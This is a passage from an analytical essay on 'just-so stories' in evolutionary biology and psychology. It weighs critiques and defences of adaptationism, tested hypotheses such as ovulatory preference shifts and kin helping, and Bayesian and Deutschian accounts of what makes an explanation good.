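The bluebirds had already appeared in Gould's 1978 *New Scientist* article against sociobiology, in which he said that Barash's explanation was plausible and might well be true. The philosopher Paula Olmos finds three separate charges in that article:

1. The evidence does not justify the conclusion. More evidence would meet this charge, and so would presenting the explanation more modestly, as a suggestion for others to investigate.
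2. The explanation relies on a single cause, natural selection, for something that probably has several. This is more serious, because confidence in one cause can discourage people from looking for others.
3. The explanation is too weak to support conclusions about how people should live. Barash had suggested that his bluebirds might throw light on human adultery.

None of these is an objection to narrative itself. Gould thought evolutionary biology should reconstruct histories, and he wanted those histories to include more kinds of cause. Olmos points out that Barash's explanation was hardly a narrative, since Barash said that a behaviour was advantageous but not how it arose.

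Only the first of the three charges is about accepting an explanation because it is plausible, and keeping them apart helps in judging replies to Gould. An explanation of bluebird behaviour could be right and well supported but have no bearing on human marriages. Patricia Gowaty, who studied eastern bluebirds, told UGA Research Magazine that their behaviour has no direct use for understanding human behaviour, although it can suggest hypotheses about it.

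Olmos thinks the third charge was probably Gould's main motive. Gould belonged to Science for the People, a left-wing group that opposed the use of science to justify oppressive policies. His motive doesn't affect whether the argument about the control is sound.

### Is it wrong to try another adaptive explanation?

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr defends the first of the four styles in *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?* (1983). He says that every science tries another hypothesis when one fails. Researchers who wanted to know how birds find their way investigated the sun, the stars, magnetism and smell, among other things, and nobody accused them of telling stories. The method has also produced discoveries. Asking why veins have valves helped William Harvey discover the circulation of the blood.

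The comparison with navigation holds only in part. Birds do find their way home, so they must have some means of doing it, and ruling out the sun makes the remaining candidates more likely. A trait such as the chin may have no function at all. Ruling out one function makes the others more likely, but it also makes it more likely that the trait is a by-product.

Mayr gives another reason why biologists should turn to chance only after every attempt to explain a trait by selection has failed. Almost any evolutionary change might have happened by chance, he says, but probably nobody could ever prove that it did. Biologists can, however, make selection probable by showing that it would favour the trait.

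This argument is weaker. Biologists can always think of another possible advantage, so under Mayr's rule they may never get to the other explanations. Mayr also treats by-products as a kind of chance, although they are often testable, as the suggestion about the front legs of Tyrannosaurus shows. And showing that selection *would* favour a trait does not show that it *did*. Barash's explanation would meet the first standard if driving off an unfaithful mate benefits a male, whether or not the males he studied were doing that.

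Dennett gives a better reason for starting with selection. He imagines a strong chess player who secretly writes down a restriction on her own play, such as never moving her queen diagonally. Her opponent knows only that one exists. His best plan is to assume that she can make any legal move, and to change his mind when she keeps passing up good ones. He might leave an undefended piece on her queen's diagonal to see whether she takes it. In the same way, biologists can discover what limits evolution by working out the best design and noticing where organisms fall short of it.

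This seems sound as a research method, but the opponent learns about the restriction only if he is willing to conclude that one exists. If he explains each missed capture as part of a deeper strategy, he may never find out. Dennett acknowledges that there might really be a deeper strategy, which makes evidence of a restriction hard to gather. So biologists may test adaptive explanations first, as long as they count failures as evidence against them.

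One defence of adaptationism does not even require that. *Adaptationalist imperatives and panglossian paradigms* (1985) argues that the alleged defects are essential features of research under any "extremal" theory, meaning one that assumes some quantity is maximised or minimised. The usual example from physics is that light takes the quickest path. When a ray bends unexpectedly, physicists look for something in its way rather than abandon the principle. The paper adds that constraints on evolution themselves need an adaptive explanation, unless they are entirely non-biological.

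That may be a reason to keep the theory of natural selection when one application of it fails, but not to believe the next application. The comparison with light is also doubtful, because chance eliminates most of the useful mutations before selection can spread them, and nothing similar happens to rays of light.

### Did Gould and Lewontin attack a caricature?

All three critics say that the paper misrepresents its target. Mayr doubts that the average evolutionist splits organisms into traits and calls each one optimal. He quotes the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky, who wrote in 1956 that selection does not act on separate traits. Mayr calls an attack on such a narrow position "breaking in open doors". David Queller parodied the 1979 paper in *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox* (1995), which says that Gould and Lewontin described "(or invented)" a class of biologists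 who always make the same mistake.

Gould and Lewontin had expected this reply. They granted that biologists admit other causes in principle, but said that biologists go back to telling adaptive stories when they study an actual organism. A critic would need evidence of what biologists do in practice to refute this, and a statement of principle like Dobzhansky's doesn't provide it. But Gould and Lewontin had little evidence about practice either. They call the faulty procedure "common" and support this with a handful of examples they chose themselves, including a museum label and a case from 1899. Nobody in the exchange counted how many published explanations had passed a test.

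Queller refers to a study of the paper's influence, which found that many of the articles citing it mention the alternatives to adaptation, explain why they do not work in the case at hand, and settle on an adaptive explanation. Queller takes this as a sign that the alternatives have not been very fruitful. It could equally mean that the paper succeeded, since Gould and Lewontin had asked for the alternatives to be considered. The right reading depends on whether those articles tested the alternatives or merely mentioned them.

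The critics also concede a good deal. Mayr calls the attack on unsupported adaptive explanations "fully justified", though he says the most absurd ones were several generations old. Queller admits that sociobiologists in the 1970s rushed out hypotheses, sometimes with little regard for evidence, and compares them to gold rush prospectors too busy staking claims to have their nuggets tested. But he says that other scientists would describe Gould and Lewontin's "storytelling" as generating hypotheses, and that testing takes time.

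That is a fair excuse for leaving a hypothesis untested, but not for presenting it as a conclusion. Barash could have tested his explanation himself, using a few more nests and the instruments he had, but he published without doing so.

Dennett's complaint is partly about the paper's readers. He first heard of the paper from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who told him that it had shown adaptationism to be "completely bankrupt". Dennett said in a letter on the blog Sandwalk (2011) that one of his chief aims in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* had been to correct this impression among philosophers and social scientists. Nothing in the paper justifies Fodor's conclusion. Gould and Lewontin regarded selection as the most important mechanism of evolution, and a few badly supported explanations cannot show that the rest are false.

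Biologists can also go wrong by *rejecting* an explanation because it sounds implausible. An essay in the Boston Review by a defender of adaptationism accuses Gould of this for dismissing the idea that a male praying mantis might benefit from being eaten by his mate. Annoyed by Gould's dismissal, Maydianne Andrade studied the redback spider, whose males somersault into the female's jaws while mating. She found that the males do gain from being eaten. Those who were eaten fertilised more of the female's eggs than those who survived, and females who had eaten a mate were less likely to mate again soon.

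The same essay points out that Gould sometimes offered non-adaptive explanations without evidence. He suggested that the simple rules by which blue-footed boobies decide which chicks to care for may be a side effect of the small brains that birds inherited from distant ancestors. If someone accepts this explanation because it sounds right, it is as much a just-so story as any adaptive one.

### When plausibility might be enough

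Dennett agrees with the core of the second view. He describes the fault as the laziness of a biologist who hits on a clever explanation and never tests it, presumably because it is too good a story not to be true. His example is the aquatic ape theory, which holds that human ancestors spent a long period living partly in water and became upright, hairless and fatty as a result. The more conventional explanation places these changes on the savanna. Dennett calls both just-so stories, and says that fitting the facts does not show that either is right. But he credits Elaine Morgan, the aquatic theory's best-known advocate, with drawing surprising predictions from it and inviting others to attack it.

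But he thinks some explanations need no further test. Hardly anyone doubts that eyelids evolved to protect the eye, although nobody has "properly tested" it. He also defends Gould for accepting an adaptive explanation of why periodical cicadas emerge from the ground in large numbers every 13 or 17 years. Both numbers are prime, and the explanation is that a prime cycle makes it hard for predators with shorter cycles to keep meeting the cicadas.

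If cicadas emerge every $c$ years and a predator is abundant every $p$ years, then once the two have coincided they will coincide again after the lowest common multiple of $c$ and $p$. With a cycle of 16 years, a predator on a 4-year cycle would meet every emergence:

$$\operatorname{lcm}(16, 4) = 16$$

With a cycle of 17 years, the same predator would meet only every fourth one:

$$\operatorname{lcm}(17, 4) = 68$$

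Dennett did not know whether anyone had confirmed the explanation, but thought Gould entitled to treat it as established until someone proved otherwise. This is too generous, because the arithmetic shows only that a prime cycle would help if the cicadas had predators with regular cycles of a few years, not that they had any. The eyelid explanation has plenty of independent evidence, even though nobody set out to collect it. Everyone has seen eyelids close when something comes near the eye, and people who cannot close theirs tend to suffer damage to the eye's surface. To support the cicada explanation equally well, someone would have to start by looking for the predators.

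## Third view: a just-so story is a hypothesis that has not been tested yet

Every hypothesis starts out untested. The third view holds that "just-so story" is a rude name for a hypothesis at that stage, and that what matters is what researchers do with it next. David Barash, whose bluebird study Gould attacked, and the biologist John Alcock have both defended evolutionary explanations in this way.

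The psychologist Robert Kurzban does the same in *Just So Stories Are (Bad) Explanations. Functions Are Much Better Explanations*, a response to Anthony Gottlieb's *New Yorker* article of September 2012. Gottlieb had reviewed a book by Barash and complained about evolutionary storytelling, but he also favoured an evolutionary explanation of his own. Female chimpanzees, unlike women, develop conspicuous swellings on their rumps when fertile. Gottlieb suggested that the swellings dwindled after human ancestors began to walk upright. The swellings would have made walking harder and used up energy and water, and males would have seen less of them once females stopped climbing trees in front of their faces.

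Kurzban replies that this is a just-so story too, and that there is nothing wrong with offering an explanation that might be false. He then looks for ways to check it. Orangutans also lack the swellings, so he asks whether they walk upright more than chimpanzees do, and guesses that they don't. He also wonders why women have no signal that would leave walking unaffected, such as a change of colour. These are rough tests, since orangutans might lack swellings for some other reason, but they raise questions that researchers could answer by studying living apes.

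Kurzban also accuses the critics of hypocrisy. He says they call their own explanations hypotheses and other people's stories, when "in truth, they are both". He complains that journalists and scholars praised a theory of willpower as a limited resource, although he considers it unfalsifiable. This may show that critics are inconsistent, but it doesn't support Barash's explanations. Kurzban doesn't think all stories are equally good. He calls Kipling's tales very bad explanations because they conflict with what biologists know about how traits arise and rarely yield a falsifiable prediction.

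Costello and colleagues list the biologist Jerry Coyne among those who have accused evolutionary psychology of being unfalsifiable, citing a 2003 work of his. In *Is evolutionary psychology worthless?* (Why Evolution Is True, 2012), Coyne defended the field against a similar charge. He wrote that people who dismiss it as storytelling do not know how it now operates, and that to be consistent they would also have to dismiss research on how animal behaviour evolved. He still thought that some of the work in evolutionary psychology was bad.

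People who tell evolutionary stories do not always test them. On the antifeminist forums that Bachaud and colleagues studied, users often followed a story with advice on how men should behave, for example when they are nervous about approaching women. The third view gives a clear reason to object to this, because the users skipped the testing.

### Four levels

Ketelaar and Ellis (2000), in *Are evolutionary explanations unfalsifiable?*, argued that critics confuse claims at different levels of generality, and the psychologist Laith Al-Shawaf has since made a similar argument. Costello and colleagues distinguish four levels:

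1. The general theory is evolution by natural selection, which includes the spread of genes through help to relatives.
2. A middle-level theory applies the general theory to one area of life. Robert Trivers's parental investment theory, from 1972, concerns how much each parent puts into its offspring.
3. A hypothesis follows from a middle-level theory. For example, the sex that invests more in offspring will be choosier about mates, and the other sex will compete for them.
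4. A prediction states what researchers will find if the hypothesis is true. Women, who invest more because of pregnancy, should take longer than men to decide whether to have sex with someone.

A failed prediction counts first against the hypothesis it came from, but it can also count against the broader theory behind that hypothesis. According to Trivers, the sex that invests more in offspring is choosier about mates. Males should therefore be choosier in species where they invest more. Costello and colleagues report that this is true of Mormon crickets, red phalaropes (a wading bird), and some pipefish and seahorses. This was a good test because the idea that females are choosier simply because they are female predicts the opposite.

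Another prediction from the same theory has weaker support. If women want partners who provide for children, they should tend to leave husbands who don't. The evidence varies between cultures, and Costello and colleagues point out that some countries forbid women to divorce and that some wives stay for fear of violence. Their explanation is reasonable, and researchers could test it by checking whether the pattern is clearer where women can leave safely. But Costello and colleagues also say that the theory should be judged on the cumulative weight of the evidence and not necessarily on any single prediction, and they do not say how much contrary evidence would be enough to reject it.

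### Starting from a theory or from a fact

Researchers can derive a hypothesis from a theory before they know the facts, or they can notice a fact and invent a hypothesis to explain it.

Costello and colleagues illustrate the first approach with a 2015 study of the curve in women's lower backs. Pregnancy moves a woman's centre of mass forward and strains her spine, and a wedge-shaped vertebra in her lower back reduces the strain. The researchers reasoned that ancestral men would have had more children if they preferred women whose spines could cope well with pregnancy. They worked out from medical research on backs that the best angle of curvature was 45.5 degrees. They then showed men pictures of women altered to vary the angle, and the men gave the highest ratings to angles close to 45.5 degrees.

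The number makes this prediction risky. It came from research that had nothing to do with attractiveness, so the researchers could not have adjusted it to match the men's ratings. The result still doesn't show that the preference evolved for the proposed reason, because men might have learned to like backs that look healthy.

Men's preference for women with narrow waists relative to their hips illustrates the second approach. Researchers began with the preference and asked what advantage it could have given ancestral men. They proposed that a narrow waist was a visible sign of fertility. The preference can't test this hypothesis, since they invented the hypothesis to explain it. They needed a further prediction, such as that women with narrower waists are more fertile. Costello and colleagues say later research has confirmed this link.

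Costello and colleagues consider both approaches legitimate as long as they lead to new predictions. In their view, a hypothesis invented for a known fact becomes an "unfalsifiable 'just-so story'" only if nobody tests its predictions or if converging evidence for it never accumulates. This confuses *untested* with *untestable*, because a hypothesis does not become unfalsifiable when researchers neglect it. The condition about converging evidence is also a mistake, because it would make any such hypothesis that failed its tests a just-so story, even though the failure shows that the hypothesis was testable.

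The third view is more convincing in its simpler form, in which "just-so story" describes the state of the research. An explanation then stops being a just-so story once researchers test it, whether it passes or fails.

### Do women's preferences change at ovulation?

If evolutionary psychologists really test their stories, some should have failed. *Evolutionary Psychology and Feminism* (2011) says that research will support some hypotheses, falsify others and lead to changes in the rest. Costello and colleagues searched the literature for failed hypotheses and described three in detail. They chose cases they found especially convincing, so their examples show that some hypotheses are refuted but not how often.

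The best-known case is the dual-mating hypothesis. It holds that women want a committed partner who will provide for their children, but can also benefit from a brief affair with a man who has better genes. Because women can conceive only around ovulation, the hypothesis predicts that they will be more attracted to signs of good genes on their fertile days. Researchers took these signs to include masculinity, symmetry, dominance and intelligence.

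Early studies supported the prediction. Between 1998 and 2007, several teams reported that women were more attracted to symmetrical men, masculine faces, low voices or dominant behaviour during the fertile phase than at other times.

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, reached different conclusions in 2014. Gildersleeve and colleagues combined 134 effects from 50 studies. They found small shifts when women judged men as short-term partners and none when women judged them as long-term partners, as the hypothesis predicts. Wood and colleagues combined 58 studies and found no significant shift towards the supposed signs of good genes.

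Pooling studies cannot remove a weakness that they share, and the early studies had relied on imprecise methods of dating ovulation, such as asking women where they were in their cycles. If the shift is real, this should have made it harder to detect. Suppose that women's ratings of masculine men rise by $d$ points on fertile days, and that researchers assign a fraction $m$ of the sessions in each group to the wrong phase. The difference they observe will be:

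$$(1-m)d - md = (1-2m)d$$

With 30 per cent of the sessions in the wrong group, the observed shift would be only 40 per cent of the true shift. Better dating should therefore have revealed larger shifts.

Two studies from 2018 dated ovulation more carefully. Jones and colleagues followed 584 women, assessed ovulation from their hormones, and found no link between ovulation and a preference for masculine faces. Throughout the cycle, the women liked such faces more in short-term partners than in long-term ones. Jünger and colleagues tested 157 women, using urine tests for the hormone that triggers ovulation. They had registered their plan in advance, which made it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. The women found men more attractive on fertile days, but the increase was not specific to masculine men. A 2020 study of real conversations between men and women had similar results.

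The hypothesis also failed for intelligence, which is highly heritable and which women value in a partner. Studies found no shift towards intelligent men, although Costello and colleagues acknowledge that one "would have been touted as major support". They suggest that women may take too long to notice a man's intelligence for it to affect a brief affair. That might be true, but it is the kind of excuse critics complain about, since a success would have counted for the hypothesis and the failure hardly counts against it. Researchers could test it by telling women how intelligent each man is and checking whether a shift appears.

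Genetic data from before modern contraception suggest that only 1 to 2 per cent of children had a father other than their mother's partner. This seems low if women commonly had affairs to get good genes for their children. But nobody had worked out what rate the hypothesis implies, and Costello and colleagues accept that the figure does not falsify it.

Some of the hypothesis's originators have since weakened their claims. In 2023, Gangestad and colleagues wrote that claims based on the early studies "were likely too bold" and that attempts to repeat the findings had produced more negative results than positive ones. They still thought that some preferences probably do change, but that any shifts are fairly weak, confined to particular traits or dependent on circumstances.

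Costello and colleagues conclude that research has refuted the dual-mating hypothesis in its original form. They also mention recent attempts to separate the hypothesis from the prediction that preferences shift. If those attempts succeed, the hypothesis fails their own condition that a hypothesis must be false if its prediction is false. The evidence against the shift is strong, but the idea that women benefit from affairs with men who have better genes may still be true.

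### Uncles who help their relatives

Exclusive homosexuality in men is an evolutionary puzzle, because any genes that contribute to it should become rarer if the men who carry them have fewer children. In 1975, the biologist E. O. Wilson suggested that such genes could persist if homosexual men helped their relatives raise more children.

Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, gives the amount of help required. A gene for helping relatives spreads if

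$$rB > C$$

where $C$ is the cost to the helper, $B$ is the benefit to the relative, and $r$ is their relatedness, the probability that a given gene in one is also in the other through recent shared ancestry. A man's relatedness to his own child is $\tfrac{1}{2}$. He is also related by $\tfrac{1}{2}$ to a full brother or sister, who passes on half of their genes, so his relatedness to a niece or nephew is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{4}$. If he forgoes $k$ children and his help results in $n$ extra nieces and nephews, the gene spreads only if:

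$$\tfrac{1}{4}n > \tfrac{1}{2}k, \quad \text{so} \quad n > 2k$$

To break even, he therefore needs two extra nieces or nephews for each child he forgoes, and they must be children who would not have been born or survived without his help. Suppose he forgoes two children and has two sisters who would each have raised two without him. With his help, each sister would have to raise four. Costello and colleagues say that no existing evidence comes close to showing an effect of this size.

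That argument is slightly less decisive than it looks, because the number of extra nieces and nephews needed depends on how many children the men forgo. Costello and colleagues note that in many societies families arranged marriages, so men who were attracted to men often had children anyway. If such men had on average only half a child fewer than other men, one extra niece or nephew would offset the loss. Nobody knows the figure for ancestral populations.

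Researchers have also tested whether these men help their relatives more than other men do. The best support comes from Samoa, where studies in 2007 and 2012 found that fa'afafine, who are born male, live in a feminine role and are attracted to men, were somewhat more willing than other men to put resources into nieces and nephews. A later study found a similar tendency among the muxes of Oaxaca in Mexico. But researchers studying the Urak Lawoi, whose kathoeys also typically present as women, found no link between sexual orientation and generosity to relatives.

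The prediction has failed in industrialised countries. Studies in Canada, Japan, Spain, the United States and the United Kingdom found that homosexual men do not report investing more in their relatives' children than heterosexual men do. In one study, homosexual men gave less money to their siblings. A defender could reply that families in these countries often reject gay sons, who would otherwise have helped. If so, men whose families accept them should help more, but Costello and colleagues find no strong evidence of a special tendency to help.

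Even the Samoan results give only limited support, because they concern willingness to help. To show that the help was enough, researchers would have to count the extra children who were born or survived because of it.

The remaining case, the mate deprivation hypothesis, failed more obviously. It held that men evolved to more readily commit rape when they have no other way to reproduce, and it predicted more coercion by men with few partners. In a 1996 study of 156 young heterosexual men, those who reported more consensual partners were more likely to report having used force. Two later studies had similar results. This evidence depends heavily on what men were willing to admit, but a result opposite to the prediction is harder to explain away than a weak one.

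### What a failed prediction says about the past

These cases show that researchers can test predictions about how people behave now, but the original complaint was about explanations of how traits arose. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that an evolutionary hypothesis includes two claims, that a psychological mechanism exists and that it evolved by selection, and that an experiment by itself tests only the first. If the mechanism does not exist, the second claim fails too, because there is nothing for selection to explain.

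That is true, but while the 2018 studies could have refuted the claim about selection, they could not have confirmed it. Even if they had found a shift towards masculine men, it might have been a side effect of a general increase in sexual interest.

It also means that many refutations in psychology are little help with the giraffe's neck. Everyone agrees that the neck exists, so the dispute is only about the second claim. The research on homosexuality is the most useful of the three examples here, because everyone also agrees that homosexual men exist, and the studies tested a proposed reason why selection did not remove the genes involved. If these men do not help their relatives enough, that reason is probably wrong.

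Costello and colleagues count the cheater-detection hypothesis, that selection produced a special ability to spot cheats, among the strongly supported ones. In the experiments behind it, people solve a logical puzzle more easily when it is about catching someone who takes a benefit without doing what was required in return. Selection might explain this, but so might a lifetime of practice at noticing when others break bargains, and we can't tell from the improved scores alone which explanation is right.

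Costello and colleagues reply that evolutionary psychologists combine several kinds of evidence, and they reproduce a framework from Schmitt and Pilcher's *Evaluating evidence of psychological adaptation* (2004). Its eight categories of evidence range from genetics and medicine to comparisons between cultures and species. Schmitt and Pilcher applied it to traits such as pregnancy sickness and an easily learned fear of snakes. Combining evidence helps when a rival explanation fits the evidence in only some categories, but much less when the rival predicts the same results in all of them.

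Costello and colleagues propose that disgust evolved to protect people from disease. They say the hypothesis would be false if disgust had no systematic relationship to signs of infection, did not recur across cultures or had nothing to do with avoiding disease. Stating these conditions is useful, but disgust could pass all three tests without having evolved for this purpose, because people everywhere could learn that rotten meat makes them ill.

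Learning would not so easily explain a rise in disgust during pregnancy, when the immune system is weaker. Costello and colleagues cite a study that found such a rise. This is the finding that best separates their explanation from learning, but they class it as extra support whose absence would not necessarily have falsified their hypothesis.

They also argue that researchers in their field set themselves a higher standard than those in many other behavioural sciences, because they have to show both that a mechanism exists and that selection produced it. An evolutionary hypothesis does need more evidence than a claim about behaviour alone, but that is a reason to be more cautious about accepting it. We have to judge whether the field meets the standard one hypothesis at a time.

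### Is the general theory too well protected?

*American Psychologist* published Costello and colleagues' article in January 2026 with commentaries by David Moore and David Geary and a reply. According to the reply, *Beyond falsifiability* (2026), both commentators agree that evolutionary psychology's hypotheses are falsifiable. Costello said the same to PsyPost, a psychology news site (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026, *Evolutionary psychology is unfalsifiable?*).

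However, Moore (2025), in *Components of evolutionary psychology are falsifiable*, accepts only that "some components" of the theory can be falsified, and objects that the field protects its core assumptions. Costello and colleagues themselves say, following Lakatos, that the middle-level theories form a protective belt that insulates the core from disproof.

Protecting natural selection in this way is harmless, because the evidence for it comes from across biology and an unexpected result in a survey of students is no reason to abandon it. But Moore identifies a more specific assumption, that many of the mechanisms behind human behaviour evolved by natural selection. The jewelweed study is evidence that selection can act on flowers, but it does not test this assumption about people.

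The revised prediction about rumours of promiscuity shows how a theory can be protected from a failed prediction. In 1990 researchers expected such rumours to harm a rival in any context, but in 1996 they expected harm only in some contexts. Costello and colleagues say that this change refined sexual strategies theory, the middle-level theory involved. The failed prediction therefore improved the theory without counting against it.

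The dates count in favour of the revision. Sexual strategies theory, which distinguishes long-term from short-term mating, appeared in 1993, so the researchers did not have to invent that distinction to explain the rumours' effects in the 1996 study. But uniform harm would have supported the 1990 prediction, and mixed effects supported the later one. The theory therefore ruled out less than either prediction did. The results would have counted against the theory only if the rumours had made no difference, or had made women more attractive to men looking for a wife.

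Rubin (2025) also points out that, on Lakatos's approach, failed replications do not logically refute a theory, and researchers may ignore them for a time or use them to develop it further. This makes it awkward to appeal to Lakatos while presenting a series of failed replications as proof that hypotheses can be falsified. Costello and colleagues partly avoid this difficulty by using "refutation" for evidence that undermines a hypothesis without strictly contradicting it. Their evidence against the dual-mating hypothesis is of this kind.

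Moore's broader assumption can still lose support, even if no single experiment could refute it. If selection hypotheses about human behaviour usually failed, and explanations based on learning or by-products usually succeeded in their place, it would be reasonable to give up the assumption. To find out how often selection hypotheses fail, someone would need to take a large set of published ones, chosen without regard to their results, and count how many survived testing. Costello and colleagues instead offer three failures and a longer list of successes, all of which they selected themselves.

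Costello and colleagues also say that the leading explanation of male homosexuality is now another selection hypothesis, in which the genes involved persist because they increase the number of children that female relatives have. Gould and Lewontin complained about replacing one selection hypothesis with another, but this one makes a new prediction, that the female relatives of homosexual men will have more children than other women. Costello and colleagues also allow that male homosexuality may be a by-product of development rather than an adaptation.

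### Are evolutionary explanations superfluous?

Moore's other objections would apply even if every part of the theory were falsifiable. He says falsifiability is necessary for a good theory but not sufficient, a point accepted in the reply. He also argues that natural selection creates nothing: it filters traits, changing how common they are in later generations, while only development can build an adaptation in an individual. He concludes that evolutionary explanations of behaviour will always be less useful than developmental ones, and often superfluous.

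The sieve argument is correct for a single generation, because selection can only favour variants that already exist. But over many generations, selection affects which variants are common enough to combine with new mutations. It can therefore help explain how a complicated organ evolved, even though every individual organ has to grow.

Developmental and evolutionary explanations also answer different questions. Knowing how a camel's hump grows would not explain why camels have humps and horses do not. Moore is often right that development is the better place to look for ways to change a behaviour. But "always" is too strong, because an evolutionary hypothesis can lead researchers to facts about behaviour that they would not otherwise have looked for. The reply makes this argument, and the study of women's backs is a good example.

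Moore and Geary had been on opposite sides before. In *How deep do we have to go to rehabilitate evolutionary psychology?*, Moore, Witherington and colleagues (2022) answered a commentary by Geary and two other psychologists. Moore and his co-authors argued that evolutionary psychology's commitment to adaptationism is incompatible with taking development seriously, and that the changes proposed by evolutionary-developmental psychologists did not go deep enough. Geary seems closer to Costello and colleagues, who rely on his research on sex differences in their article. In the abstract of their 2026 reply, they dispute Moore's description of the field as "narrow" and his claim that evolutionary explanations are superfluous, but attribute no objection to Geary.

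## Fourth view: explanations differ by degree in how much they rule out

Few of the results so far have been conclusive. Even the ovulation studies counted heavily against the dual-mating hypothesis without refuting it. The fourth view suits such cases because it treats the difference between just-so stories and other explanations as one of degree. Its supporters compare explanations by how strongly each one led them to expect what they then observed.

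Their measure is likelihood, the probability of an observation if a given hypothesis is true. This is easy to confuse with the probability that the hypothesis is true. Kipling's tale and the legend of the Angel Gabriel both give the camel's hump a likelihood of 1, but at most one of them can be true.

### Comparing likelihoods

Suppose botanists have two explanations of why a desert flower smells of rotting flesh. The sharp one is that the smell attracts the flies that pollinate the plant, and the vague one is that it helps the plant in some other, unspecified way. A botanist will watch a flower for a day to see whether a fly comes first, a bee comes first, or nothing comes.

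If the sharp explanation is true, a fly is the most probable result, but a bee might get there first, or insects might be scarce that day. Say the probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The vague explanation gives no reason to expect one result more than another, so each has a probability of 1/3.

Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives the effect of a result $E$ on the odds between the sharp explanation $S$ and the vague one $V$:

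$$\frac{P(S \mid E)}{P(V \mid E)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(V)} \times \frac{P(E \mid S)}{P(E \mid V)}$$

The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the likelihoods. If the botanist starts with even odds and considers only these two explanations, the results are:

| What the botanist sees | Likelihood, sharp | Likelihood, vague | Ratio | New probability of the sharp explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
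| A fly comes first | 0.8 | 1/3 | 2.4 | 71% |
| A bee comes first | 0.1 | 1/3 | 0.3 | 23% |
| Nothing comes | 0.1 | 1/3 | 0.3 | 23% |

If a bee comes, the probability of the vague explanation rises to 77 per cent, but only because its rival gave a bee a lower probability. Someone with no idea what will happen would also give each result 1/3. The ratio between the vague explanation and plain ignorance is therefore 1 for a fly, a bee or an empty flower, so nothing the botanist could see would make the vague explanation any better than having no explanation.

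One flower is weak evidence, but the ratios multiply across flowers if the flowers are independent. If flies come first at eight of ten flowers, the odds are $2.4^8 \times 0.3^2$, or about 99 to 1 in favour of the sharp explanation. If each of the three results occurs at three of nine flowers, the odds are about 99 to 1 against it. Ten flowers in the same bad summer for flies may provide little more evidence than one.

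The example also helps with Duhem's problem, that a defender can always blame an auxiliary assumption. The likelihood of 0.1 for an empty flower already allows for days when flies are scarce. The defender may blame such a day, but the explanation's odds still fall by more than two thirds, because such days were improbable to begin with. A second empty flower, on an independent day, reduces the odds by the same factor again.

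### Why the opposite result has to count

Likelihoods also limit what someone can claim as support. Before the botanist looks, there are two ways for a hypothesis $H$ to be true: together with the result $E$, or without it. So:

$$P(H) = P(H \mid E)\,P(E) + P(H \mid \neg E)\,P(\neg E)$$

The right-hand side is the average of the two beliefs the botanist might end up with, weighted by how probable each result is. It equals the belief the botanist started with. Rearranging gives:

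$$[P(H \mid E) - P(H)]\,P(E) = [P(H) - P(H \mid \neg E)]\,P(\neg E)$$

If seeing $E$ would raise the probability of $H$, the left side is positive. The right side must then be positive too, so *not* seeing $E$ would lower the probability of $H$. In the example, the overall probability that a fly comes first is about 0.57, halfway between 0.8 and 1/3. Seeing a fly first raises the probability of the sharp explanation by about 21 percentage points, and seeing anything else first lowers it by about 27. The two changes cancel when each is weighted by the probability of the outcome that causes it.

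In *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky turns this into an everyday test. His main example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their trials in 1631. An evil life proved the accused guilty, and so did a good one, because a witch was thought to pretend to be virtuous. Both fear and calm in prison counted as proof. Running away also showed her guilt, but if she stayed, the devil was said to have detained her.

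Yudkowsky points out that anyone following a single trial heard only one half of each pair. "She was afraid, so she must have something to hide" sounds reasonable until someone asks what the court would have concluded if she had been calm. In many just-so stories, too, the fault shows only when we work out what the storyteller would have said about the opposite fact.

His other example is the belief, during the Second World War, that Japanese Americans had organised a secret "Fifth Column". Some people took the absence of sabotage as a sign that one existed and was waiting to act. But the absence of sabotage was weak evidence against a Fifth Column. Such a group might have had a 90 per cent chance of doing nothing at first, but sabotage was less likely still if no such group existed.

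When there are more than two possible results, the rule allows opposite results to both support a hypothesis. If witches lived either very wickedly or very piously, both kinds of life would be evidence of witchcraft, but an ordinary life would then have to be evidence of innocence. The accusers Spee described accepted no result as evidence of innocence.

Yudkowsky concludes that nobody can plan to confirm a theory, only to test it, because no plan can be expected to raise confidence in a "fixed proposition". The proposition has to stay fixed for this to hold, because someone who changes the story after each result can go on feeling confirmed indefinitely without miscalculating a probability.

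### Explanations that are hard to vary

The physicist David Deutsch thinks this freedom to change the story is the real trouble with myths. In his 2009 TED talk, *A new way to explain explanation*, he argues that testability cannot distinguish science from other thinking, since any crank who announces that the sun will go out next Tuesday has made a testable prediction.

He illustrates this with the Greek myth of the seasons. Hades, god of the underworld, kidnaps Persephone, the goddess of spring, and lets her go on condition that she returns regularly. While Persephone is away, her mother Demeter, goddess of the earth, is sad and makes the world cold and barren. If the myth were true, winter would come everywhere at once. The Greeks could have refuted it by visiting Australia, where it is summer during the Greek winter.

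But Deutsch says they would have learned little by doing so, because they could easily have changed the myth to fit. They could have said that Demeter, when upset, banishes the heat from her surroundings into the other hemisphere. The details could have been replaced even before anyone had heard of Australia. In a version Deutsch made up, Persephone escapes from Hades and returns every spring for revenge, cooling his underworld and driving its heat up to the surface. This explains summer as well as the original does, although its events are in many ways the opposite.

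The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans towards the sun for half the year. The details of this explanation can't be swapped for others. A surface tilted away from a source of heat receives less of it, and the axis of a spinning ball in space keeps pointing in the same direction. People can check both facts without knowing anything about seasons. The tilt also explains why the sun is higher in the sky in summer, and it implies that the two hemispheres have opposite seasons. If they had turned out to have the same seasons, Deutsch says, defenders of the tilt would have had no way to change the explanation to fit.

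David Deutsch considers an explanation good if it is hard to vary while still explaining what it is meant to explain. In *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory* (2015), he calls an explanation bad if it seems not to account for the facts in question, if it seems to conflict with other good explanations, or if people could easily adapt it to account for anything. He adds that scientists reject most theories on such grounds without doing an experiment.

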